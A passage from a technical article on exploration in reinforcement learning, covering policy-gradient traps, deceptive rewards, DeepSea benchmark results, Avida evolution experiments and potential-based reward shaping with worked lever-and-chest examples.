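More samples would not fully solve the problem for a policy gradient learner, because the gradient it estimates is itself very small. A learner that followed the exact gradient with a step size of 1 would need about 22 updates to raise both probabilities to 0.5 if it started from p = q = 0.2, and about 5,200 if it started from p = q = 0.01. In longer tasks, the gradient for each step is multiplied by the probabilities of the correct actions at all the other steps. In a 20-step lock where each correct action has probability 1/4, the gradient for each step's logit is about 7 × 10⁻¹³.

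Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a stronger result for a chain of H + 2 states with a reward at the far end. The learner has four actions, and only one of them leads towards the reward. The discount factor is H/(H + 1), and the adjustable parameters are the action probabilities themselves. If the correct action has a probability below 1/4 in every state, and no action's probability is 0 or 1, then

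‖∇ᵏV‖ ≤ (1/3)^(H/4) for every k up to H/(40 log 2H) − 1

The gradient is the case k = 1, and higher values of k are higher derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes nearby. Some optimisation methods use second derivatives to escape from flat regions, but here those are tiny too. For H = 1,000, the gradient and the second derivative are both below 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy's return is at least 125 below the best possible. The constants are loose, and the formula covers the gradient only in chains of more than about 560 steps, but the 20-step lock shows that the same problem appears in much shorter chains.

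Agarwal and colleagues stress that the result applies to methods that search for a policy with a small gradient, and that other algorithms can learn the chain in a polynomial number of steps. Their paper also shows that exact information can help the natural policy gradient, which changes each logit in proportion to the action's advantage without scaling the change by how often the policy reaches that state. With exact advantages, this method comes within ε of the best return after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, where γ is the discount factor.

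If the learner can observe whether the latch is up, this method raises both probabilities from 0.01 to above 0.5 in 10 updates instead of 5,200. It is this fast because it is given the exact advantage of opening the chest after a pull. A learner that has to estimate that advantage from its own episodes raises the latch in 1 of every 100 episodes and then opens the chest in 1 of every 100 of those, so it still needs about 10,000 episodes to get its first evidence.

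### Convergence in the limit

The convergence theorem of Watkins and Dayan applies to the combination lock, because a fixed share of random actions keeps the learner trying every action in every state. The theorem guarantees that Q-learning will eventually succeed, but it puts no limit on how long that takes.

Agarwal and colleagues proved a similar result for policy gradients. Exact gradient ascent on logits eventually reaches the best policy if every state has a positive probability of starting a training episode. They gave no rate and conjectured that convergence can be exponentially slow. The guarantee does not cover a chain in which every episode starts at the same end.

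The covering length is the number of episodes after which the learner has an even chance of having tried every action in every state. For the lever and chest with p = q = 0.01, it is about 6,900 episodes. For a 50-step lock with two actions and random play, it is about 1.5 × 10¹⁵, which would take about 47 years at a million episodes per second. After that many episodes, there would still be a 26% chance that the learner had never seen the reward.

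Dann and colleagues also derived a guarantee for learners that take random actions, and it holds in any task their theory covers. In the worst case, their bound on the average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(H+2)), where T is the number of episodes and H is the number of steps in each episode. For a ten-step task, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many episodes.

### Finding the reward is not the same as learning to obtain it

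DeepSea is a standard test of exploration that resembles a combination lock. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a grid with N rows and N columns. The learner starts in the top left corner, and at every step it moves down one row and either left or right. The action that moves it right varies from cell to cell but stays the same across episodes. Each move to the right costs 0.01/N, and the learner receives a treasure worth 1 only if it moves right at every step. A random policy therefore finds the treasure with probability 2⁻ᴺ. As *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) points out, moving left looks best everywhere until the learner finds the treasure.

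In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (September 2026), Luo separated finding the treasure from learning to return to it. Luo gave DQN, A2C (a policy gradient method with a critic) and Disco103 (which uses an update rule discovered by automated search) 12,000 episodes each at depths N = 12, 14 and 16, and ran random policies for comparison. The table shows final success averaged across runs, excluding the best and worst few.

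| Depth | Learner | Runs that reached the goal | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A2C | 15 of 15 | 0.889 |
| 12 | DQN | 13 of 15 | 0.737 |
| 12 | Disco103 | 11 of 15 | 0.517 |
| 12 | Random | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| 14 | A2C | 12 of 15 | 0 |
| 14 | DQN | 5 of 15 | 0.078 |
| 14 | Disco103 | 6 of 15 | 0 |
| 14 | Random | 75 of 100 | 0 |
| 16 | A2C | 5 of 15 | 0 |
| 16 | DQN | 3 of 15 | 0 |
| 16 | Disco103 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
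| 16 | Random | 32 of 100 | 0 |

At depth 14, A2C reached the goal in 12 of 15 runs but ended with zero success. The count of 12 may be slightly too high, because some of these runs may have reached the last cell without collecting the treasure. Random play reached the goal in 75% of its runs, which is closer to the 77% expected if only 13 correct moves were necessary than to the 52% expected from a chance of 2⁻¹⁴ per episode. But in a separate set of runs at the same depth, Luo recorded whether A2C ever earned a positive return, which requires the treasure. It did so in 7 of 15 runs and solved the task in none of them.

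One likely reason is that a single success changes the policy too little. Suppose it raises the probability of moving right from 0.5 to 0.55 in all 14 cells on the path. Success is then about four times as likely, but still comes only once in 4,300 episodes. To succeed in one episode in ten, the learner would need a probability of about 0.85 in every cell. In Luo's separate runs, A2C's final return at depth 14 was about −0.0047, so it was still moving right about 47% of the time.

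DQN stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly, so it can learn more from one success. In the same set of runs at depth 14, it found the treasure in five and solved the task in four. This fits the explanation, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

DQN and Disco103 learned to avoid the small penalty for moving right, which made the goal even harder for them to find. At depth 16, none of the learners solved the task. A2C's final returns imply that it moved right 49% of the time, and it reached the goal about as often as random play. DQN moved right only about 2.5% of the time, which is what its remaining 5% of random actions would produce if it otherwise always moved left. Disco103 moved right less than 1% of the time and never reached the goal.

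In the deeper grids, moving left first earns more reward on average under random play. A first move to the right raises the chance of finding the treasure from 0 to 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾ but carries a penalty of 0.01/N. At depth 11, the expected gain is 0.00098 and the penalty is 0.00091, so moving right is slightly better. At depth 12, the gain is 0.00049 and the penalty is 0.00083, so moving right is worse.

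## Rewards that lead away from the prerequisite

The reward in the deeper DeepSea grids is deceptive because small policy changes that increase it lead away from the best policy. Unlike a sparse reward, which gives the learner almost no information, a deceptive reward can occur in nearly every episode and still reinforce the wrong action.

One addition makes the lever task deceptive. Suppose the room also has a dish with a rival prize, b = 0.3, which the learner collects whenever it leaves the lever alone. (Here b is the size of the prize and no longer a logit.) The chest still pays 1 after a pull, so the best policy still pulls the lever, opens the chest and earns 1 per episode. But the untrained learner opens the chest only 20% of the time, so a pull earns it 0.2 on average and leaving the lever earns it 0.3. With p = 0.1, its average return is 0.29, and the advantages are now:

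A(pull) = 0.2 − 0.29 = −0.09

A(leave) = 0.3 − 0.29 = 0.01

The learner now gets some reward in 92% of episodes, up from 2%. Pulling the lever has a positive advantage only once q is greater than b.

### The race between two skills

The expected return is J = pq + (1 − p)b. Exact gradient ascent with a step size of 1 therefore changes the two logits at each update by these amounts:

lever: p(1 − p)(q − b)

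chest: pq(1 − q)

The change for the chest is always positive, so q keeps rising. The change for the lever is negative until q passes 0.3, so p falls in the meantime. Every fall in p also slows the growth of q, because the learner can practise opening the chest for a reward only after a pull. The outcome depends on how much of p is left when q reaches 0.3:

| | q starts at 0.2 | q starts at 0.02 |
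|---|---|---|
| First change to the lever's logit | −0.009 | −0.025 |
| First change to the chest's logit | +0.016 | +0.002 |
| Updates until q passes 0.3 | about 32 | more than ten million |
| p at that point | 0.088 | about 1 in 2 million |

With the better start, p recovers and passes 0.5 after about a hundred updates in total, but with the worse start, the recovery takes roughly another ten million updates.

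A tenfold difference in q has such a large effect because p shrinks during the wait. If p stayed at 0.1, the learner that starts at q = 0.02 would reach q > 0.3 after about 530 updates. But its lever logit falls thirteen times as fast as its chest logit rises, and soon both barely change. For small starting values of q, the waiting time grows roughly like e^(b/q). The figures are order-of-magnitude estimates and assume exact gradients. At the lowest point, a learner that samples its episodes would pull the lever about once in two million episodes, so in practice it would have stopped pulling it.

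The reward therefore favours the preparation only once the learner is good enough at the follow-up. The required skill rises with the number of follow-up steps. If opening the chest took three steps, each succeeding with probability q, the learner would need q³ > 0.3, or q above 0.67. With ten steps, it would need q above 0.89.

This race affects Q-learning less, as long as the learner can see or remember whether it has pulled the lever. A few successes are enough to raise its estimate for pulling above 0.3, even if q is low. But the learner has to find those successes by chance, and until then the dish makes leaving the lever look better.

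Longer tasks can contain many such races in a row. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a chain of states in which the learner can take a reward of about 0.5 at once or continue towards a reward close to 1. They chose the rewards so that the probability of continuing falls in each state until the learner has nearly mastered the state two places closer to the end. Ignoring constants, the time needed to master each state is at least the time for the state two places closer to the end, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places further back would take about 32,000, and the state two places before that about 5.6 million.

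Li and colleagues gave their learner exact gradients, equal starting probabilities for all actions and an equal chance of starting in any state, so the delay does not come from failing to find the reward. Their theorem confirms the conjecture of Agarwal and colleagues that gradient ascent on logits can be exponentially slow. The natural policy gradient avoids this slowdown. In the lever task with a visible latch and exact advantages, it raises q from 0.02 to above 0.3 in four updates, while p falls only to about 0.05.

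### Evolving programs

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested a similar dependence on intermediate steps with Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but could not perform any of nine logic functions. A program that gained one received extra processing time, so it could leave more offspring. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The shortest program the researchers could write for it has 19 instructions. Performing EQU multiplied a program's processing time by 32, while the easiest functions only doubled it.

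| Functions that earned extra processing time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The third group failed even though its populations tested more genomes, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million in the first group, because their genomes tended to be shorter and took less time to copy. Rewarding enough simpler functions mattered, but no single one was essential. EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments that left out rewards for one or two of them. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, 22 of the 35 instructions necessary for EQU when it first appeared also served simpler functions.

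The EQU-only result is an example of a sparse reward, but that closely studied population also went through a deceptive step. One mutation destroyed a program's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs had this version of the genome, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, it lost that ability. The mutation just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 successful populations, and EQU depended on it in three of those five.

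Besides rewards for simpler functions, parasites can supply the missing selection pressure. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) removed the larger rewards for harder functions and added parasites. A host program needed at least one function to obtain resources, but a parasite that could perform the same function could infect it and take 80% of its processing time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them.

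Because of the parasites, hosts benefited from abandoning functions that had worked before. Many parasites could perform four or five functions, including ones that most hosts had already dropped, so returning to an old function gave little protection. Hosts escaped by evolving new functions, which were usually more complex. In the lever task, an opponent who emptied the dish would have a similar effect. If b fell to 0.1, pulling the lever would have a positive advantage at q = 0.2 even if the learner's skill had not improved.

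Hosts also became most complex when the parasites kept evolving in response to them. When Zaman and colleagues froze the mix of parasites halfway through, or replayed the changes from an earlier run, hosts became less complex than that, but still more complex than they did without parasites. This tests the opponent's role more directly than the hide-and-seek experiment does, because it separates the effect of an opponent that changes from the effect of one that responds.

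Evolution and reinforcement learning both try variations and favour those with better results, without information about which steps a good result requires. They also share some mathematics. In a large population without mutation, the logarithm of a variant's share changes at a rate equal to its reproductive rate minus the population's average. The natural policy gradient changes an action's probability in the same way, with the advantage in place of the difference in reproductive rates.

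Evolution in Avida differs from policy gradient learning in two ways that matter for hidden prerequisites. A population contains many variants at once, so a harmful one can survive long enough to acquire the mutation that makes it useful, while a policy gradient learner has a single policy and makes a losing action less probable. Lenski and colleagues also fixed the rate of copying errors, so mutations kept appearing at the same rate per instruction whether or not earlier ones had helped, whereas the learner at the lever tries pulling less and less often. The Avida results support the general point that intermediate steps need some advantage of their own, but because of these differences they do not predict how long a particular learner will take.

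### Turner's argument about the update equation

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) traces this kind of trap to the update rule. In its example, a language model completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. After each attempt, the algorithm adds the advantage to the logit of the chosen word. The advantage is the reward minus an estimate of the current value, which starts at 0 and is set to the latest reward after each attempt.

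The first "wedding" has an advantage of 1. If the model then tries "party", the advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the value estimate drops to 0.5. The next "wedding" therefore has an advantage of 0.5, even though the model has already received the same reward for it. This can repeat indefinitely, so the probability of "wedding" approaches 1. Turner worries that the model may never discover something better. If "We had a party at Chuck-E-Cheese" would earn 2, the model may still learn to avoid "party" before it ever tries that ending, because the other endings earn less than its current average. Turner concludes that the process "penalizes exploration".

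In this example, "party" corresponds to the lever. If the model continues with the restaurant's name after "party" with probability q and otherwise earns 0.5, the average reward for "party" is 0.5 + 1.5q, which is higher than the reward for "wedding" only if q is above 1/3.

Turner proposes subtracting the estimated value of the chosen action instead of the value of the state. Each action's logit then rises by a fixed total and stops, so the model keeps using both words and ends up choosing "wedding" about 62% of the time. The drawback is that training also stops short of the best policy, even when that policy is clear. In the lever task, even a learner that opened the chest perfectly would raise p only from 0.1 to about 0.18, because the two rewards differ by 0.7. Einhorn tested the change on a small transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly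 settled on the best strategy. The modified method kept a mixture, but its results varied between runs and may have been drifting towards equal probabilities.

Commenters on the post by Turner and Einhorn objected that the oscillation comes from the example's learning rate of 1, which makes the value estimate jump to the latest reward. They blamed the collapse on insufficient exploration. Turner replied that the proposed method converges even with a constant learning rate. The commenters are right that the oscillation is not essential, but Turner's conclusion about collapse does not depend on it, because even with exact values "wedding" has a positive advantage until its probability reaches 1. Another commenter pointed out that collapse is sometimes desirable, for example when one of the actions is murder.

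Earlier research had found that subtracting a higher baseline can protect exploration. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, compared baselines in a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. With a low baseline, even a mediocre action counts as a success, so the learner repeats it and may settle on it too early. A high baseline makes more of the learner's choices count as failures, which shifts probability towards actions it has not just tried. Some of the 15 runs with the low baseline ended on an inferior action, but every run with the high baseline found the best one. So did every run that used the policy's current value, the baseline Turner criticises.

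These runs used the natural policy gradient. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, without a baseline, this method can get stuck on inferior actions forever when it learns from samples. With the current value as its baseline and suitable step sizes, the probability of the best action almost surely stays above some positive level. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the ordinary policy gradient, with any constant learning rate, almost surely converges to the best action in a one-step task if no two actions have the same average reward.

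The guarantee for the ordinary method sets no limit on how long convergence takes. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions and exact gradients. If the learner starts with probability 0.05 on the best action, 0.01 on the second best and 0.94 on the worst, it comes close to the best policy within 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, the learner moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to escape.

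*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) attributes the trap to how each logit changes, at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. In this example, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the bad start gives the second-best action a slightly smaller advantage than the best one but five times its probability, so its logit grows more than four times as fast. The paper's modified update gives less weight to rare actions with negative advantages and escapes the trap much sooner. But it would not reverse the early updates against pulling the lever, because pulling has a negative advantage until q passes 0.3.

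These results suggest that Turner is right about the trap but overstates the baseline's role. A baseline does not change the average update, so the lever's logit falls at the same expected rate with or without one. The logit falls because the learner cannot yet use the chest well enough to make up for losing the prize in the dish. The convergence theorem for one-step tasks does not cover this problem, because the best action in those tasks always has a positive advantage.

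### When exploring means giving up reward

Exploration can be a preparatory action. In meta-reinforcement learning, a learner with a memory trains on many environments so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. It may spend the first few episodes gathering information to use in later ones. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in this kind of training. A robot chef in a new kitchen gains nothing from finding the ingredients until it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it finds them.

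One way to break the circular dependency is to teach the follow-up skill, such as cooking, separately. During training, an identifier for each environment gives the learner the information it would otherwise have to find, so it can learn to cook without searching first. A second policy then learns to find the same information by exploring.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, study the case where exploration also costs reward. They describe the failure as previously unrecognised, although it is close to the problem that Liu and colleagues had identified. It occurs when two conditions hold:

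- the best strategy requires exploratory actions that give up immediate reward;
- those actions pay off only if the learner reliably uses what it discovers.

An untrained learner does not reliably use what it discovers, so exploring lowers its total reward and training teaches it to stop exploring. It then makes few discoveries, so it has little chance to learn to use them reliably.

First-Explore trains two policies. It trains the exploit policy to maximize reward in one episode, using the record of earlier exploration. It rewards the explore policy when its episode helps the exploit policy do better than before, regardless of the rewards earned in that episode. After training, the method tests how many exploratory episodes to run before switching to exploitation. In the lever task, ignoring the reward lost by exploring would amount to removing b from the lever's update. A learner starting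 at p = 0.1 and q = 0.02 would then pass q = 0.3 after about 300 updates instead of more than ten million.

Norman and Clune compared the method with three others that train a single policy to maximise total reward:

| Method | Choice of arms | Treasure rooms | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not shown | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | not shown | −0.2 | 0.07 |
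| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In the first task, the learner makes 100 choices among several arms. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The others average 0 across environments, but some give more than 0.5. Four of the five RL² runs learned to choose only the guaranteed arm and got a total reward of exactly 50. When the researchers reduced that arm's reward to 0, RL² learned to explore and scored well, even though this version offers less reward. They left out VariBAD and HyperX because both did poorly in either version.

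The treasure rooms contain hidden rewards drawn uniformly from −4 to 2. An unexplored reward is worth −1 on average, and only a third of them are worth revisiting, for an average gain of 1 per visit. Exploring therefore pays off on average only if the learner returns to the good ones in more than three later episodes. RL² and VariBAD learned to move very little. HyperX, which adds a temporary bonus for reaching new states, moved more but mostly revisited old locations. All three moved consistently and earned reasonable totals when the researchers removed the negative rewards. In the maze, where each reward location has a 70% chance of giving −1, RL² and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot in every run.

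These comparisons support the explanation well, because the single-policy methods recovered much of their performance in the first two tasks when exploring no longer meant losing reward. They do not show that First-Explore takes little compute to train, and Norman and Clune do not claim that it does. Its explore policy also learns only to help the next exploit episode, so it can miss discoveries that need several exploratory episodes in a row. This training can be dangerous outside a simulation. A robot chef might damage a real kitchen while trying a new recipe, because negative rewards would do little to restrain its explore policy.

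## Rewarding the preparatory step directly

If the designer of a task knows which step the learner is missing, the simplest remedy is to reward that step. This is called reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps to the reward for the result. In the lever task, for example, the designer could add a bonus of 0.5 for pulling the lever.

With p = q = 0.01 and no bonus, the learner needs about 10,000 episodes on average to find the reward in the chest. With the bonus, it first receives the bonus for a pull after about 100 episodes. Once it has learned to pull every time, it needs about another 100 to find the reward in the chest, so the two waiting times add instead of multiplying. A learner that followed the exact gradient would raise both probabilities to 0.5 in about 325 updates with the bonus, compared with 5,200 without it. A pull now also earns at least 0.5 even if the learner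 never opens the chest, which is more than the dish's prize of 0.3.

The drawback is that the bonus can teach the wrong behaviour, because the learner maximises it along with the other rewards. If the dish gave a reward of 1.2, the best policy in the original task would be to take that reward and ignore the lever. With the bonus, the lever and chest together give 1.5, so the learner would learn to use them instead.

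A bonus that the learner can collect repeatedly does more damage. Suppose the learner can pull the lever as often as it likes, the episode lasts until it opens the chest, and the discount factor is 0.99. Pulling the lever forever is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, while pulling it once and opening the chest is worth 0.5 + 0.99 = 1.49. Reducing the bonus solves the problem only if it is below 0.01, because collecting it forever is worth 100 times the bonus and opening the chest is worth 1.

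### Bicycles and soccer robots

Learners have found such loops in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, earning a reward whenever it headed towards the goal and no penalty when it headed away. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

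Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, explained these failures and found a form of shaping that avoids them. Klassen (2016) gives a small example in a lecture of the same title about their paper. The learner loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back then earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, so a learner that repeats them for long enough earns more than it would by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the shaping.

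### The theorem

To apply this idea to any task, the designer gives each state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a reward for each change in potential:

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the old state, s' is the new one and γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that the rewards added by potential-based shaping don't change which policies are optimal.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of T steps. The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign, when the learner arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Discounting gives both terms the same weight, so they cancel. Only the two ends of the sum remain:

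F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_{T−1} = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, which the learner does not choose, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves the ranking of policies. By the same argument, shaping lowers the value of each action in any later state s by Φ(s), whatever the policy. Klassen points out that shaping therefore also preserves nearly optimal policies.

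The potential must be zero when the episode ends. Suppose that Φ rises to 0.5 once the learner has pulled the lever and is still 0.5 at the end of the episode. The learner then keeps the 0.5, so the shaping becomes a plain bonus. The original theorem covered tasks that never end or that finish in a single absorbing state. Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ with the 2017 correction for other episodic tasks, and they extend the guarantee to bonuses that depend on the history of training, including many novelty bonuses. Some other extensions have failed. A 2015 method for converting ordinary reward functions into potential-based form was supposed to preserve the best policy, but a 2022 proof showed that it does so only for the first action of an episode.

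Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, in a limited sense. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) states their result: for any shaping function that is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some reward function for which no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it. Other bonuses are not always harmful. For example, the one-time bonus for the lever does not change the best policy when the reward for the dish is 0.3, but does when it is 1.2. A designer who knows the environment well enough can check whether a bonus changes the best policy, but only the potential-based form is safe without that knowledge.

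### Potential-based shaping at the lever

Suppose that Φ is 0.5 once the learner has pulled the lever and 0 in every other state, including the end, and that γ = 1. The learner gains 0.5 when it pulls the lever and loses 0.5 at the next step, whatever it does:

| Episode | Reward at step one | Reward at step two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pulls the lever, opens the chest | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
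| pulls the lever, walks away | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| leaves the lever, opens the chest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| leaves the lever, walks away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are the same as without shaping. A learner that credits every action with the episode's total, as group-relative training does with an outcome reward, therefore learns exactly as before and is no more likely to reach a first success.

For a policy gradient learner that counts only the rewards from each step onwards, the shaping lowers both possible returns at the chest by 0.5 after a pull, so it acts as a baseline of 0.5 in that state. Walking away now has a return of −0.5, which makes the learner slightly more likely to open the chest next time. With q = 0.01 and a step size of 1, one such failure raises q to 0.01005. Successes raise q by less than they would without the shaping, so the average update stays the same. The failures still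 don't make the learner pull the lever more often, because the rewards for pulling it and then walking away add up to zero.

The dish also remains a trap for this learner, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), which leaves the actions' advantages unchanged.

Potential-based shaping has a much larger effect on temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning. Consider a Q-learner that can see the latch, starts with all its estimates at zero, takes a random action 10% of the time and does nothing when its estimates are tied. Shaping reduces the average number of episodes it needs to find the reward from 400 to about 21. With shaping, it first pulls the lever after about 20 episodes. If it moves its estimates halfway to their targets, the estimate for pulling rises to 0.25. If it then walks away, its estimate for walking away after a pull drops to −0.25,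 so opening the chest, still at zero, has the higher estimate. In the next episode, it pulls the lever and opens the chest with a probability of about 90%.

The Q-learner favors the lever because it has not yet learned that the 0.5 will be taken back. Its update uses only the highest estimate for the next state, where untried actions keep their starting values. In a learner with a critic, such as PPO, this preference fades as the critic learns to predict the loss. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) show in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that once the critic's predictions have fallen by exactly Φ, its errors are the same as they would be without shaping. Shaping can therefore help only before that point.

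### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The Q-learner in this example would behave the same way without shaping if its estimates for both actions after a pull started at 0.5. Wiewiora proved the general result in the note *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011, first published in 2003). Suppose one learner receives potential-based shaping and another instead starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for every action in each state s. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state, as they do under the usual ways of choosing actions in Q-learning.

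The equivalence makes it easier to see when shaping can hurt. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the learner has to reach a goal, starting values below the correct ones can make the search take exponential time. Starting values above the correct ones keep the time polynomial if the environment is deterministic, because whenever an action turns out worse than estimated, its value falls and the untried actions look better by comparison.

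It also explains why adding a constant to the potential can matter. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner whose estimates all start at Q₀. The first time it tries an action, its estimate rises only if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

where r is the ordinary reward for a step. A potential can therefore rank the states correctly and still fail to guide the learner. If Q₀ is too high, even a step in the right direction lowers the estimate, and if it is too low, a wrong step can raise it. Adding the constant c = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀ to the potential of every state except the terminal ones removes the mismatch without changing the best policy.

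Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid with starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, Q-learning found the best policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the starting estimates. The results were less reliable when every step gave a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the correct constant is then −20. Because the potential returns to zero when an episode ends, the learner gets an extra 20 for the last step, even if the episode ended only because time ran out. Some runs found the goal quickly, while others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

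### Whether shaping speeds up learning

The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but not that it speeds up learning. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the effect of shaping on training time varied with the effective horizon. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared several kinds of shaping by training PPO on two small grid tasks. The learner has to find the only opening in a wall in one task and in a line of lava in the other. It sees a window of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells and has no memory.

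One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the shortest path around the obstacles. A third group of learners received a bonus for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal, with no deduction for increasing it. The table shows success averaged over all of training, with ten runs per entry.

| Task and window | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Plain bonus |
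|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not run |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not run |

None of the 20 runs with the plain bonus learned either task. The learners went in loops, as the bicycle had. Moving back and forth between two cells was worth up to about 2 in discounted bonuses, comparable to the value of reaching the goal.

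The shortest-path potential clearly helped in the lava task, where the unshaped learner's main difficulty was finding the opening. In 88% of the episodes that ran out of time, that learner had not crossed the line. Passing through the opening is a prerequisite for reaching the goal, and the shortest-path potential rewards progress toward the opening. The straight-line potential does not account for the opening and gave no clear benefit.

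Both potentials also made the learner die more often early in training. They were negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, so stepping into the lava raised the potential to zero. With the straight-line potential, a fatal step halfway to the goal earned about 0.5, while a step in the right direction earned at most 0.12. In the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes with this potential and the larger window ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping. The best policy still avoided the lava, as the theorem requires.

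In the wall task, the unshaped learner already did well. The shortest-path potential's low average of 0.65 comes from three runs in which the learner got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small rewards a negative potential gives for standing still. They shifted the potential to reverse the sign of those rewards, but two of ten new runs failed in the same way, so the cause is still unknown.

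### How much data shaping can save

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues proved in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) that good shaping can reduce how much experience a learner needs. Their learner receives a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the best possible value of each state. The estimate may be wrong, but there must be some constant β for which βṼ(s) is at least the true value in every state. The learner uses the estimate to set the size of its exploration bonuses and to cap its own value estimates at βṼ, rather than adding a reward for changes in Ṽ.

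The cap lets the learner rule out parts of the environment. If an action looks worse than the best alternative even when the learner values the next state at βṼ, it soon stops taking that action. It then also stops visiting any states that it could reach only through such actions. Gupta and colleagues measure the learner's regret, which is its total shortfall from the best policy over T episodes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term of their bound is proportional to

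H β Ṽ_max √(S_remain A T)

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽ_max is the highest estimate, A is the number of actions and S_remain is the number of states that the estimate could not rule out. If it rules out 99% of the states, this term becomes ten times smaller.

In simulated mazes, shaping helped most when the learner started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the learner could ignore the other half. The gain was much smaller when the learner started at one end and had only one way to go.

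In the lever example, satisfying the condition on Ṽ requires some knowledge of the prerequisite. A designer who thinks the lever is irrelevant might assign zero to the state after a pull. The true value of that state is 1, and no β can scale zero up to 1, so the guarantee fails and the cap discourages the learner from pulling the lever. Giving all states the same high value would satisfy the condition but would not rule anything out.

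Later work has added only a few results of this kind. In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) proved what they believe is the first regret bound for potential-based shaping in a learner that explores without building a model of its environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that most of the theory is about safety and that analyses of the benefit remain partial. In one of the analyses it reviews, Laud and DeJong (2003) explain shaping as reducing the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. If this number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region instead of the whole environment.

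### Does the designer have to know the answer?

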